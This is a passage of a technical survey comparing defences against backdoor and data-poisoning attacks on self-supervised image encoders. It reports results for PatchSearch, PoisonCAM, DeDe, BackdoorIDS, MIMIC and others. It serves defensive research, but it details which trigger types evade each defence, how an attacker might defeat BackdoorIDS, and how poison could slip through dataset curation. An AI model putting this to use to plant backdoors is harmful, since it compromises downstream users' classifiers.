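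| Encoder and poisoning ratio | Recall | Precision | Attack success, no defence | PatchSearch | i-CutMix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL, ResNet-18, 0.5% | 98.0% | 58.8% | 42.0% | 0.7% | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| MoCo-v3, ViT-B, 0.5% | 98.8% | 48.3% | 34.5% | 0.8% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| MoCo-v3, ViT-B, 1% | 99.0% | 59.5% | 51.2% | 1.5% | 8.8% | 0.8% |

About half of the deleted images were clean, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.6 points. On triggered images, the accuracy of the ViT-B encoder at 0.5% poisoning recovered from 46.9% to 64.5%, almost the 64.6% of an encoder trained on clean data.

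PatchSearch also worked when the target class came from the downstream task. Tejankar and colleagues added 700 patched pictures of one type of food to ImageNet-100 and trained a food classifier on the resulting encoder. The attack succeeded on about 63% of triggered images without the defence and on less than 1% with it.

The search works poorly when the backdoor is weak. On a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2, where the attack succeeded only 14.2% of the time, just over half of the 20 top-ranked images were poisoned. Tejankar and colleagues therefore searched with a ViT-B encoder, which is easier to backdoor, and trained the ResNet-18 on the filtered data. The attack success rate fell to 0.8%.

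The encoder used for the search doesn't have to be fully trained. One BYOL encoder produced 3,145 false positives after 60 passes over the data and 1,927 after 200. The search took 1.5 hours, compared with about 16 hours for training a ViT-B, so most of the extra time goes to the additional training run.

A defender has to guess the size of the trigger. Tejankar and colleagues suggest trying several window sizes and keeping the one whose poison scores vary most relative to their average, since a badly chosen window gives most images similar scores. With this rule, the defence also worked against patches of 75 and 100 pixels.

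The defender also can't know beforehand whether the data contains poison. PatchSearch deleted about 6,000 images from clean ImageNet-100, more than in any of the poisoned runs in the table. The number of deletions is therefore not evidence of an attack, and somebody has to look at the top-ranked windows.

### Pasting in pieces of other images

i-CutMix pastes a random crop of one training image into another and adjusts the loss to the share of the area that each contributes. In a test with Rottweiler as the target class, it reduced the false positives of a ViT-B encoder from 1,412 to 268. Pasting in a black square left 1,333 and random noise left 1,480, so covering part of the image does not explain the effect. Tejankar and colleagues believe that real image fragments force the encoder to use the whole picture instead of one small region.

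This defence removes less of the backdoor than PatchSearch, but it requires no search or deletions. It also raised accuracy on ordinary images by about five points with both versions of MoCo, but only slightly with BYOL.

A trainer might instead use a masked autoencoder, which this patch attack affects less. When Tejankar and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder on 1% of the labels, an undefended, poisoned masked autoencoder had 65.7% accuracy and 98 false positives, while a MoCo-v3 encoder protected by both defences had 78.2% accuracy and 17 false positives. With 10% of the labels, the accuracy gap shrank to about one point.

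### Finding the trigger by masking

In *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023) kept most of PatchSearch but replaced Grad-CAM, which they considered unreliable at locating the trigger. Their method, PoisonCAM, blacks out parts of an image and checks whether the image's cluster assignment changes.

The defender makes 256 copies of an image and blacks out one random 60×60-pixel window in each. Most windows miss the trigger, so most copies land in the same cluster. A copy that lands elsewhere gets a score of 1, because its window probably covered the trigger. Every other copy gets a score between 0 and 1 that grows with its distance from the cluster's centre. The map of likely trigger positions is

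$$A = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{256} a_j\, m_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{256} m_j}$$

where a_j is the score of copy j, and m_j is 1 for the pixels blacked out in that copy and 0 elsewhere. The value at a pixel is thus the average score of the copies in which it was hidden. A pixel hidden in four copies with scores of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.7 gets 0.9. The window with the highest total becomes the candidate trigger, and the remaining steps closely follow PatchSearch.

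Qian and colleagues reran PatchSearch with its official code to compare the two methods. The table shows their results beside the original ones, all for ViT-B encoders trained with MoCo-v3 on ImageNet-100 at a poisoning ratio of 0.5%.

| | PatchSearch, original | PatchSearch, rerun | PoisonCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images deleted | 1,567 | 12,808 | 1,571 |
| Recall | 98.8% | 84.4% | 98.7% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 5.4% | 49.3% |
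| Attack success, no defence | 34.5% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Attack success after the defence | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after the defence | 70.2% | 66.9% | 69.7% |

PoisonCAM clearly beats the rerun of PatchSearch but only roughly matches the original PatchSearch results. At 1% poisoning, its precision was 64.3%, compared with 20.9% in the rerun and 59.5% in the original experiments. Qian and colleagues attribute PatchSearch's weak results in the rerun to Grad-CAM, but that doesn't explain why the method did so well in the original experiments.

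The attack success left in the rerun was 24.5% for "laptop", 15.1% for "pirate ship", and 3.5% or less for each of the other eight target classes. PatchSearch may therefore fail badly on some targets, and averages can hide this.

The abstract's comparison of 96% with 3% makes the gap look larger than it is. The figures are the percentage of the 100 top-ranked windows that captured the trigger for one target class, Rottweiler. PatchSearch, which scored 3%, still cut the attack's success rate on that class from 63.9% to 0.4%.

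### Taking both crops from the same area

Composite attacks such as CorruptEncoder need one crop to show the object and the other to show the trigger. Zhang and colleagues prevent this with localized cropping. The trainer takes the first crop at random, enlarges that region by a set fraction, and takes the second crop from inside the enlarged region. The two crops then usually show the same things, whether the object, the trigger or neither.

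The table gives results for CorruptEncoder with MoCo v2. ContrastiveCrop is an existing method that aims the crops at the main object.

| Cropping during training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random crops | 61.2% | 89.9% |
| ContrastiveCrop | 62.1% | 90.8% |
| Localized, region enlarged by 50% | 61.0% | 84.1% |
| Localized, region enlarged by 30% | 58.5% | 17.1% |
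| Localized, region enlarged by 20% | 56.3% | 0.9% |
| Localized, region enlarged by 10% | 55.7% | 0.8% |
| No random cropping | 31.1% | 2.0% |

Localized cropping stops the attack but lowers accuracy by about five points, far less than giving up random cropping does. It also cut the success rate of the stronger CorruptEncoder+ from 97.8% to 0.8%. No setting in the table removes the backdoor while preserving accuracy. The attack depends on crops from distant parts of a picture, which also teach the encoder which things belong together.

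Localized cropping lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 56.2% even when the training images were clean. PatchSearch lowers accuracy much less but requires an additional training run.

Localized cropping may do little against SSL-Backdoor, because nearby crops of a patched image are more likely than distant ones to both contain the patch. Saha and colleagues found that the attack nearly fails when only one view contains the patch. The published results for localized cropping cover only CorruptEncoder and CorruptEncoder+, so its weakness against SSL-Backdoor is a guess.

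### Attacks these defences were not built for

Tejankar and colleagues state that PatchSearch assumes a patch smaller than the objects in the picture. PoisonCAM makes much the same assumption, since it looks for a trigger that one small window can hide. Both methods were tested only on patch triggers. If the trigger were a pattern spread over the whole image, blacking out one window would leave most of it visible. Localized cropping would not separate the pattern from the object either, because every crop would contain both.

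Ordinary blur weakens CTRL's fine colour pattern. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Chen, Gui and colleagues, CTRL succeeded on 11% to 22% of triggered images when training included blur and on 40% to 81% when it did not. On ImageNet-100 with blur, its success rate never exceeded 4.7%.

BLTO's optimised trigger withstands blur, and deleting the poisoned images might not help much either. Chen, Gui and colleagues found that the trigger had a success rate of 80% to 90% on CIFAR-10 even with encoders trained on clean data. It resembles the target class so strongly that it hardly needs a backdoor to work. Poisoning mattered more on ImageNet-100, where it raised the success rate by 23 to 47 percentage points compared with a clean encoder.

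Noisy Alignment does use a patch, so PatchSearch might be expected to find it. Chen, Gui and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-100.

| | MoCo v2 | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| Images deleted | 38,710 | 28,666 |
| Recall | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Precision | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Attack success after the defence | 61.0% | 77.1% |

With MoCo v2, the defence deleted about 30% of the training set and removed 46% of the poisoned images. Deleting 30% at random would have removed about 30% of them. Without a defence, the attack had success rates of 84.8% and 97.1% in the main experiments, so most of the backdoor remained.

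The reason for this failure is unclear. The backdoor was strong, so a weak attack like the one Tejankar and colleagues saw with MoCo v2 is an unlikely cause. A composite contains a whole reference image, so Grad-CAM may highlight the Rottweiler in one half instead of the patch in the other. PoisonCAM might do better on composites, but Qian and colleagues tested it only on the patch attack.

An attacker can also blend a faint trigger into the images instead of adding a patch. When Chen, Gui and colleagues did this, the success rate of Noisy Alignment rose from 82.3% to 88.2%.

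They also proposed raising the minimum crop size from 20% to 80% of the image as a defence. In a Noisy Alignment composite, each picture fills half of the image, so a crop that large always shows parts of both. The attack success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.5%, but accuracy also fell, from 66.1% to 42.9%. Removing random cropping altogether gave an attack success rate of 0.9% and an accuracy of 36.1%.

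Localized cropping might work as well with smaller drawbacks, because Noisy Alignment uses nearly the same layout as CorruptEncoder. Chen, Gui and colleagues don't report testing it.

### From 127,000 images to a billion

None of these defence experiments used a training set much larger than ImageNet-100, which has 127,000 images, and many used a small ResNet-18. CLIP trained on 400 million images, roughly 3,000 times as many, and DINOv3, a self-supervised encoder that Meta released in 2025, trained on about 1.7 billion. Nobody appears to have published a test of PatchSearch, PoisonCAM or localized cropping at close to that scale.

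PatchSearch's settings would have to change for a dataset of 400 million images. On ImageNet-100, 1,000 clusters hold about 127 images each, so 650 poisoned images can dominate several clusters. In the larger dataset, each cluster would hold 400,000 images, and two random samples would almost certainly miss the poisoned ones. Tejankar and colleagues saw this effect on a small scale when they took two samples from each of 100 clusters and found no poisoned images among the 20 ranked highest.

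Keeping 127 images per cluster would require about three million clusters and scoring about 25 million images. The search would still take less compute than the training, as it does on ImageNet-100, but the trainer would also need a first encoder to search with. A smaller encoder might be enough if the attack works on it.

The number of false alarms would also grow with the dataset. In the BYOL experiment, PatchSearch deleted about 0.4% of the clean images. At the same rate, it would delete about 1.5 million clean images from a set of 400 million. Losing them would hardly affect training, but anyone trying to confirm an attack would have to find perhaps a few hundred poisoned images among all the deleted ones.

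Large datasets also go through curation, which the experiments on ImageNet-100 leave out. The developers of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, removed near-duplicates and kept web images that resembled those in established datasets. For DINOv3, they also grouped images into clusters and sampled evenly across them. Nobody designed these steps to stop poisoning, and their effect could go either way:

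- Removing near-duplicates would probably have deleted most of the birthday-cake pictures in CC3M. It would do little against 650 different photographs that share only a small patch.
- Keeping images that resemble an established dataset would discard much of the web, but an attacker can patch photographs that look like ImageNet's.
- Even sampling across clusters can increase the poison's share. Suppose that 100 poisoned images form one of 10,000 clusters in a pool of ten million. Drawing 100 images from every cluster would raise their share from 0.001% to 0.01%.

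The choice of defences for such datasets has changed little. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) compares defences for curated training sets, including PatchSearch and Deep k-NN, which looks for poisoned images by their average distance to their nearest neighbours. Zhou and colleagues (2026) still name PatchSearch as the defence for poisoned pretraining data, although they also list newer attacks with imperceptible triggers and triggers that differ from image to image.

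The largest relevant search so far appears to be of CC3M's three million images. It found the birthday cake pictures, which were nearly identical and therefore much easier to spot than a patch on hundreds of different photographs.

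## Checking and repairing an encoder obtained from someone else

PatchSearch and similar defences need the training images, which someone who downloads a finished encoder does not have. That user has the encoder's weights and perhaps a few thousand clean images, and can use them to test the finished classifier for a backdoor, screen each image before classifying it, or train a clean copy of the encoder.

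### Testing the finished classifier

Jia and colleagues tried three existing defences on classifiers that inherited a backdoor from BadEncoder, and all three failed.

Neural Cleanse compares the sizes of the smallest patterns it finds for the different classes. Its anomaly index for class k is

$$\frac{|s_k-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{MAD}(s)}$$

The anomaly index for class k is |s_k − median(s)| / (1.4826 · MAD(s)), where s_k is the size of the pattern for class k and MAD(s) is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The index stayed below the alarm level of 2 for all three BadEncoder classifiers. It can miss a backdoor when the sizes vary a lot between classes. For example, if the median is 60 pixels and the MAD is 20, a target class that needs only 20 pixels scores 40/29.7 ≈ 1.35.

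MNTD trains many small classifiers, some with backdoors, and then uses their outputs on a set of test inputs to train another network to tell the two groups apart. It did no better than guessing on the BadEncoder classifiers, possibly because the backdoors it learns from enter through labelled training data, while theirs came from an encoder.

PatchGuard tries to prove that no patch of a given size, anywhere in the image, can change a correct prediction, rather than looking for backdoors. It could not prove this for any test image. The proof requires most of the network's local features to be unaffected by the patch, and a 10×10 square in a 32×32 image may affect nearly all of them.

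Scanners do little better on encoders trained on poisoned data. In *SSL-Cleanse*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) backdoored CIFAR-10 encoders with "airplane" as the target class, trained linear probes on three datasets, and ran two scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, on the probes. ABS stimulates individual neurons, reconstructs a trigger from those that favour one class, and raises an alarm if that trigger works on more than 88% of images.

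| Attack | Probe trained on | Neural Cleanse (alarm above 2) | ABS (alarm above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 2.05 | 0.89 |
| SSL-Backdoor | STL-10 | 1.42 | 0.34 |
| SSL-Backdoor | GTSRB | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 1.52 | 0.52 |
| CTRL | STL-10 | 1.28 | 0.44 |
| CTRL | GTSRB | 1.16 | 0.37 |

Both scanners raised an alarm only for the SSL-Backdoor probe trained on CIFAR-10, and by a small margin. STL-10 also has an airplane class, so guessing the attacker's target class was not enough to detect the backdoor. Some of these backdoors may have been too weak to detect, since SSL-Backdoor often has a low success rate on CIFAR-10.

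### DeDe: rebuilding the image from its embedding

A user can instead leave the classifier unchanged and check every image that reaches it. Hou and colleagues' method, DeDe, looks for a mismatch between an image and its embedding, which any successful trigger creates. For example, if a trigger gives a picture of a cat the embedding of an airplane, a network that turns embeddings back into images should produce something unlike the cat.

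1. The user freezes the suspect encoder f and collects unlabelled images. These may come from a different dataset, and up to 1% of them may contain the trigger.
2. The user trains a decoder to rebuild each image x from its embedding f(x) and a random 10% of its small square patches. The patches supply colours and textures that the embedding leaves out.
3. When checking a new image, the user shows the decoder only 1% of the patches, so that it has to rely on the embedding.
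4. The user flags the image if the rebuilding error is more than 1.5 times the average error in training.

With M for the mask that hides the patches, h_e for the small network that encodes the visible ones, and h_d for the decoder, the error is

$$\ell(x)=\big\lVert x-h_d\big(f(x),\,h_e(M\odot x)\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

DeDe does not require triggered embeddings to form a tight cluster or lie apart from clean ones, which are the traces DRUPE removes. Hou and colleagues found that it worked as well on DRUPE as on BadEncoder. In a test where 1% of the images were triggered, it caught 98.5% of DRUPE's triggered images and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the clean ones. Because clean images were so much more common, it raised about three false alarms for every triggered image it caught.

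DeDe did worse on CTRL, which spreads its trigger over the whole image. It caught 90.0% of the triggered images but flagged 19.3% of the clean ones. Hou and colleagues also changed the method for this attack by training the decoder with 25% of the patches visible and adding random embeddings far from the clean ones to its training. A user who doesn't know the attack wouldn't know to make these changes.

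The detection rates may also depend on a threshold that users could not choose. In the tests where half the images were triggered, the share of triggered images missed was almost always the same as the share of clean images flagged, for example 6.9% each for BadEncoder. This suggests that the researchers picked the threshold by using their knowledge of which images were triggered, instead of the 1.5 rule. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random triggered image has a larger error than a random clean one, and it was 0.98 for BadEncoder, above 0.99 for DRUPE and 0.91 for CTRL.

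Training the decoder on 50,000 images took 71 minutes on one RTX 4090 graphics card.

### BackdoorIDS: covering the image piece by piece

*BackdoorIDS* describes a check that needs no additional images or training. It covers progressively more of an image and tracks how the embedding changes. An active trigger dominates the embedding, so covering other parts of the image changes the embedding little. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the embedding jumps to one that fits the rest of the image. A clean image's embedding changes gradually as more of the image is covered.

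To check an image for a trigger, the user divides it into a 16×16 grid and covers the 256 squares one at a time in random order, embedding the image at each step. The user discards the last quarter of the embeddings, because even a clean image's embedding changes abruptly when almost nothing is visible. The user then averages the cosine distances between the first five embeddings and multiplies the result by a factor s to get a radius. DBSCAN, a method that groups points connected by short steps, uses this radius to cluster the remaining embeddings. If it finds more than one group, the image probably carries a trigger.

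If the first five embeddings of a clean image are 0.01 apart on average and s is 5, the radius is 0.05, and a sequence that moves in steps of 0.01 or 0.02 stays in one group. For a triggered image, the first five embeddings might be 0.0005 apart on average, which makes the radius 0.0025, so a jump of 0.3 splits the sequence in two.

The researchers compared this method with DeDe, training DeDe's decoder on STL-10 because a user would not have the encoder's training data. The table shows their results next to the original DeDe results with STL-10. Each cell gives the share of triggered images caught, then the share of clean images wrongly flagged. BadCLIP and BadVision are attacks on CLIP encoders, and the BadCLIP figures in the last two columns are for a vision transformer.

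| Attack | Trigger | DeDe, original | DeDe, rerun | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Patch | 96.5% / 8.2% | 89.0% / 18.5% | 95.8% / 17.4% |
| DRUPE | Patch | 95.5% / 8.3% | 69.9% / 20.9% | 82.8% / 19.2% |
| CTRL | Whole image | 81.0% / 19.3% | not tested | not tested |
| BadCLIP | Optimised patch | 88.0% / 19.3% | 55.1% / 28.0% | 95.8% / 25.8% |
| BadVision | Whole image | not tested | 7.0% / 29.7% | 97.0% / 23.8% |

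DeDe did worse in the rerun on all three attacks that both tests covered, and its detection rate fell most on BadCLIP. The rerun tested BadEncoder on house numbers and DRUPE on traffic signs. These images look little like the STL-10 photographs that the decoder had learned to rebuild, which probably raised its error on clean images. DeDe's 7.0% on BadVision means that it flagged triggered images less often than clean ones.

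Both methods have a serious problem with false alarms. BackdoorIDS flags about one clean image in five or six for the small encoders and one in four for CLIP. If every flagged image counts as an error, its protection is expensive:

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, BackdoorIDS | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.5% | 4.5% | 79.1% | 65.7% |
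| DRUPE | 83.1% | 7.6% | 75.0% | 56.0% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 99.99% | 4.1% | 61.4% | 46.9% |

Hou and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy for DeDe, but they seem to have measured accuracy only on the images that passed the filter. In the rerun, which used a stricter measure, DeDe lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 44.4% on DRUPE.

BackdoorIDS had a lower detection rate for DRUPE, but many of the images it missed were harmless. The trigger worked on about half of them, compared with 90% of the images BackdoorIDS caught.

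A user can reduce false alarms by accepting fewer detections. With an 8×8 grid, false alarms on BadCLIP fell from 25.8% to 6.7%, but the share of triggered images caught fell from 95.8% to 86.4%. The user also has to choose the factor s, for which the researchers used 5 with small ResNets and 50 with CLIP and LLaVA. The method is vulnerable to heavy compression, and failed completely on BadCLIP when JPEG quality dropped below 40.

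The check takes about 0.03 seconds per image on a small encoder. With LLaVA, it adds 3.2 seconds to the 9.9 seconds the model takes to answer.

An attacker who knows about BackdoorIDS could try to make triggered embeddings less stable. The FIDA attack on face encoders already trains them to change sharply when someone adds noise to the image. Such embeddings might start far enough apart to give a large radius, which could hide the later jump. Nobody appears to have tested BackdoorIDS against such an attack.

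### The Platonic defence: comparing the encoder with trusted ones

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect encoder with other encoders. Large encoders trained separately tend to represent the same images as similar, an observation known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If two trusted encoders place an image among pandas and the suspect encoder places it among Rottweilers, the suspect encoder may be reacting to a trigger.

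The embeddings of different encoders have different lengths and meanings, so the user cannot compare them directly. The user trains a network that converts them all to a common form and gives each combination a score, the energy E:

$$-E=\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(h^{s},h^{r_k}\big)+\beta$$

Here h^s is the converted embedding from the suspect encoder, h^{r_k} is the one from trusted encoder k, and α and β are learned numbers. Training uses ordinary, unlabeled images. It lowers the energy when all the embeddings come from one image and raises it when the suspect encoder's embedding comes from a different image. A triggered image should then have a high energy, even though the network saw no triggers in training.

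Chen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal energy function, the average energy gap between mismatched and matched embeddings is at least the mutual information between the suspect and trusted embeddings, a measure of how much each reveals about the other. The proof covers embeddings paired at random, but triggered images do not produce random pairs. A trigger that moves a Doberman's embedding close to those of Rottweilers might make the suspect and trusted embeddings disagree too little to notice.

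The same approach can repair an embedding instead of rejecting the image. The user trains a second network to remove noise from the suspect encoder's embeddings, using the trusted embeddings as a guide. In 20 steps, this network moves a suspicious embedding towards one that fits the trusted encoders, and the downstream classifier then receives the corrected embedding.

The main tests used DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2 as the trusted encoders, and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet as the suspect one. The correction cut the average success rate of the seven attacks (SSL-Backdoor, CorruptEncoder, CTRL, BLTO, Noisy Alignment, BadEncoder and DRUPE) from 99.2% to 3.4%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.6% to 66.5%, and accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly, to 77.5%.

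About three quarters of the remaining average success rate came from Noisy Alignment, an attack by the same research group, which still worked on 18.2% of images. The success rates of the other six attacks sum to about 6 percentage points, so CTRL and DRUPE can each have had a success rate of at most about 6%. Training both networks together cut the rate for Noisy Alignment to 4.2%.

The attacks' average success rate without any defence was 99.2%, so each must have succeeded at least 94% of the time. In other groups' poisoning experiments on ImageNet-100, neither SSL-Backdoor nor CTRL comes close to that rate. The backdoors here were therefore probably stronger than an attacker could plant by poisoning data alone. A weaker trigger, which moves embeddings only part of the way to the target, would be less harmful but might also cause less disagreement.

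Chen and colleagues also reran DeDe and found that it reduced the attacks only with the loss of most of the accuracy on ordinary images. This is the second independent test in which DeDe performed well below its originally reported results.

The defence depends on the trusted encoders being clean. In a test with four trusted encoders, the attack success rate was 0% when all four were clean and when the attacker compromised any single encoder other than SigLIP2. It rose to 25.7% when the attacker compromised SigLIP2 alone, and to 70.3% when the attacker compromised both SigLIP2 and DINOv2.

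A user who already has two trusted encoders could build the classifier on one of them instead. The defence makes more sense when the suspect encoder is better at the task, perhaps because its developers trained it on medical or satellite images. The trusted encoders might represent such images too poorly to correct it. The main experiments don't cover that case because they use ImageNet.

### Distilling a clean copy

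Run-time checks leave the backdoor in place. Distillation is meant to remove it by training a new network, the student, to imitate the suspect encoder, the teacher, on clean images. These images don't contain the trigger, so the student should learn the useful behaviour without the backdoor.

Saha and colleagues tested this in 2021 with CompRess, a method for transferring what a self-supervised encoder (the teacher) has learned to another network (the student). For each image, CompRess converts the teacher's similarity scores between that image and a large set of others into a probability distribution, then trains the student to reproduce it. The student therefore learns which images belong together, but its embedding can differ from the teacher's.

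In one distillation experiment, the teacher was a MoCo v2 encoder trained on ImageNet-100 with a trigger patch on every image of the target class. Distilling it with a clean quarter of the dataset cut false positives from 1,683 to 38, or from 34% to 0.8% of the images that could be misclassified. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. A quarter of ImageNet-100 is about 32,000 images, which is manageable, but a quarter of CLIP's training data would be 100 million.

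MIMIC, which Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, needs only 2,000 clean images, 4% of the encoder's training set in their experiments. The student starts with random weights and minimises

$$L=L_0+\lambda_1L_1+\lambda_2L_2$$

L₀ is the cosine distance between the student's and the teacher's embeddings of the same image, and L₁ is the ordinary contrastive loss. L₂ compares, at each layer, where in the image the two networks respond most strongly. A small additional network estimates each layer's mutual information with the final embedding, and the layer's weight in L₂ depends on this estimate. With a base weight of 1 and a scaling factor of 0.5, four layers with estimates of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would have weights of about 0.33, 0.78, 1.22 and 1.67.

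Han and colleagues justify these weights with a theorem that later layers share more information with the final embedding. The theorem holds for any network in which each layer feeds only the next, whether or not the image has a trigger, so it doesn't show that the backdoor is somewhere else. Their better evidence comes from one poisoned encoder, where the measured mutual information rose from layer to layer for clean images but stayed negligible for triggered ones.

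Without L₂ and the layer weights, the student's attack success rate was 69.0%, even though the student started from random weights and trained on clean images. Closely imitating the teacher's embeddings was evidently enough to copy much of the backdoor. The student in the CompRess experiment inherited little of its teacher's backdoor, but that backdoor came from poisoning and was much weaker than BadEncoder's, with a 34% success rate.

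The table gives averages over six combinations of pretraining dataset and downstream task. All the repairs used the same 2,000 clean images.

| Repair | BadEncoder: accuracy | BadEncoder: attack success | SSL-Backdoor: accuracy | SSL-Backdoor: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 97.7% | 72.9% | 50.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.2% | 17.5% | 70.4% | 16.9% |
| Unlearning the pattern that DECREE recovers | 68.7% | 78.1% | 65.9% | 14.7% |
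| MEDIC, an older method that also trains a fresh copy | 65.8% | 14.0% | 66.3% | 10.6% |
| MIMIC | 76.8% | 8.1% | 74.5% | 9.8% |

MIMIC seems to preserve accuracy on average, but only because a gain on the house-number dataset SVHN offsets losses elsewhere. For BadEncoder, accuracy rose by about 7 points on SVHN and fell by 2.0 to 3.8 points on the other four combinations. The highest remaining attack success rates were also on SVHN, at 12.3% and 18.1%. These rates don't show that the backdoor survived, because Jia and colleagues found much higher rates on SVHN even with clean encoders.

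MIMIC still weakened the attack when a quarter of the supposedly clean images contained the trigger. An attack designed to make clean and triggered behaviour indistinguishable to MIMIC succeeded only 33.3% of the time before the repair and 11.9% after it. Han and colleagues did not test DRUPE or any trigger that covers the whole image.

Most users would be repairing a clean encoder without knowing it, so the accuracy lost in that case matters too. Han and colleagues report accuracies of 72.22%, 81.33% and 75.32% on three tasks after applying MIMIC to clean encoders. These match the figures for the backdoored encoders to the second decimal, which separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce. The same set may appear in both tables by mistake, so it is uncertain how much accuracy a clean encoder loses.

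### SSL-Cleanse: finding the trigger and unlearning it

Zheng and colleagues designed SSL-Cleanse for poisoned encoders, on which DECREE was right only about half the time. It adapts Neural Cleanse by replacing classes with clusters of embeddings. The user needs the encoder and a small set of unlabelled images, which need not come from the encoder's training data.

The user first has to decide how many clusters to use. For each candidate number, the user clusters the embeddings and computes each image's silhouette score:

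$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),b(i)\}}$$

Here a(i) is the image's average distance to the other images in its cluster, and b(i) is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the score is 0.75. A standard rule picks the number of clusters at which the curve of average scores bends most sharply. On ImageNet-100, this rule gave 20 clusters instead of 100, apparently because of noise in the scores. Averaging each score with those for neighbouring numbers of clusters before applying the rule gave a more accurate number.

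For each cluster, the user then searches for two patterns that move images from other clusters into it. One search finds the pattern that covers the least of the image, which suits patch triggers. The other finds the faintest pattern, whatever its area, which suits CTRL. If the pattern for one cluster is unusually small or faint, SSL-Cleanse flags the encoder and identifies that cluster as the likely target. A second stage trains the encoder to stop responding to the recovered patterns.

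Zheng and colleagues tested 1,200 encoders. The first stage, detection, had an average success rate of 82.2% on ImageNet-100, so it gets roughly one encoder in six wrong. Repair reduced the average attack success rate to 0.3%, and they report little loss of accuracy. Their method targets poisoning attacks such as SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, not BadEncoder or DRUPE. DRUPE could be difficult for it because the attack places images with the same trigger near several reference images, which may fall into different clusters.

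### The methods side by side

| Method | What the user needs besides the encoder | Tested on DRUPE | Tested on a whole-image trigger | Detects or removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeDe | Unlabelled images, preferably similar to the encoder's training data | Yes, with much weaker results in a rerun | Yes: CTRL, with adjusted settings, and BadVision, where it failed | Detects triggered images | About an hour of training; 18–30% false alarms in the rerun |
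| BackdoorIDS | Nothing | Yes | Yes: BadVision, but not CTRL | Detects triggered images | 17–28% false alarms; many embeddings per image |
| Platonic defence | Two trusted encoders and unlabelled images | Yes | Yes: CTRL | Detects triggered images and corrects their embeddings | Two more encoders and a 20-step correction for each image |
| CompRess distillation | Clean unlabelled images, a quarter of the training set | No | No | Removes the backdoor | 5.5 points of accuracy; a new training run |
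| MIMIC | 2,000 clean images | No | No | Removes the backdoor | 2–4 points of accuracy on most BadEncoder tasks; a new training run |
| SSL-Cleanse | A small set of unlabelled images | No | Yes: CTRL | Detects backdoored encoders and removes the backdoor | Two pattern searches per cluster; a small reported loss of accuracy |
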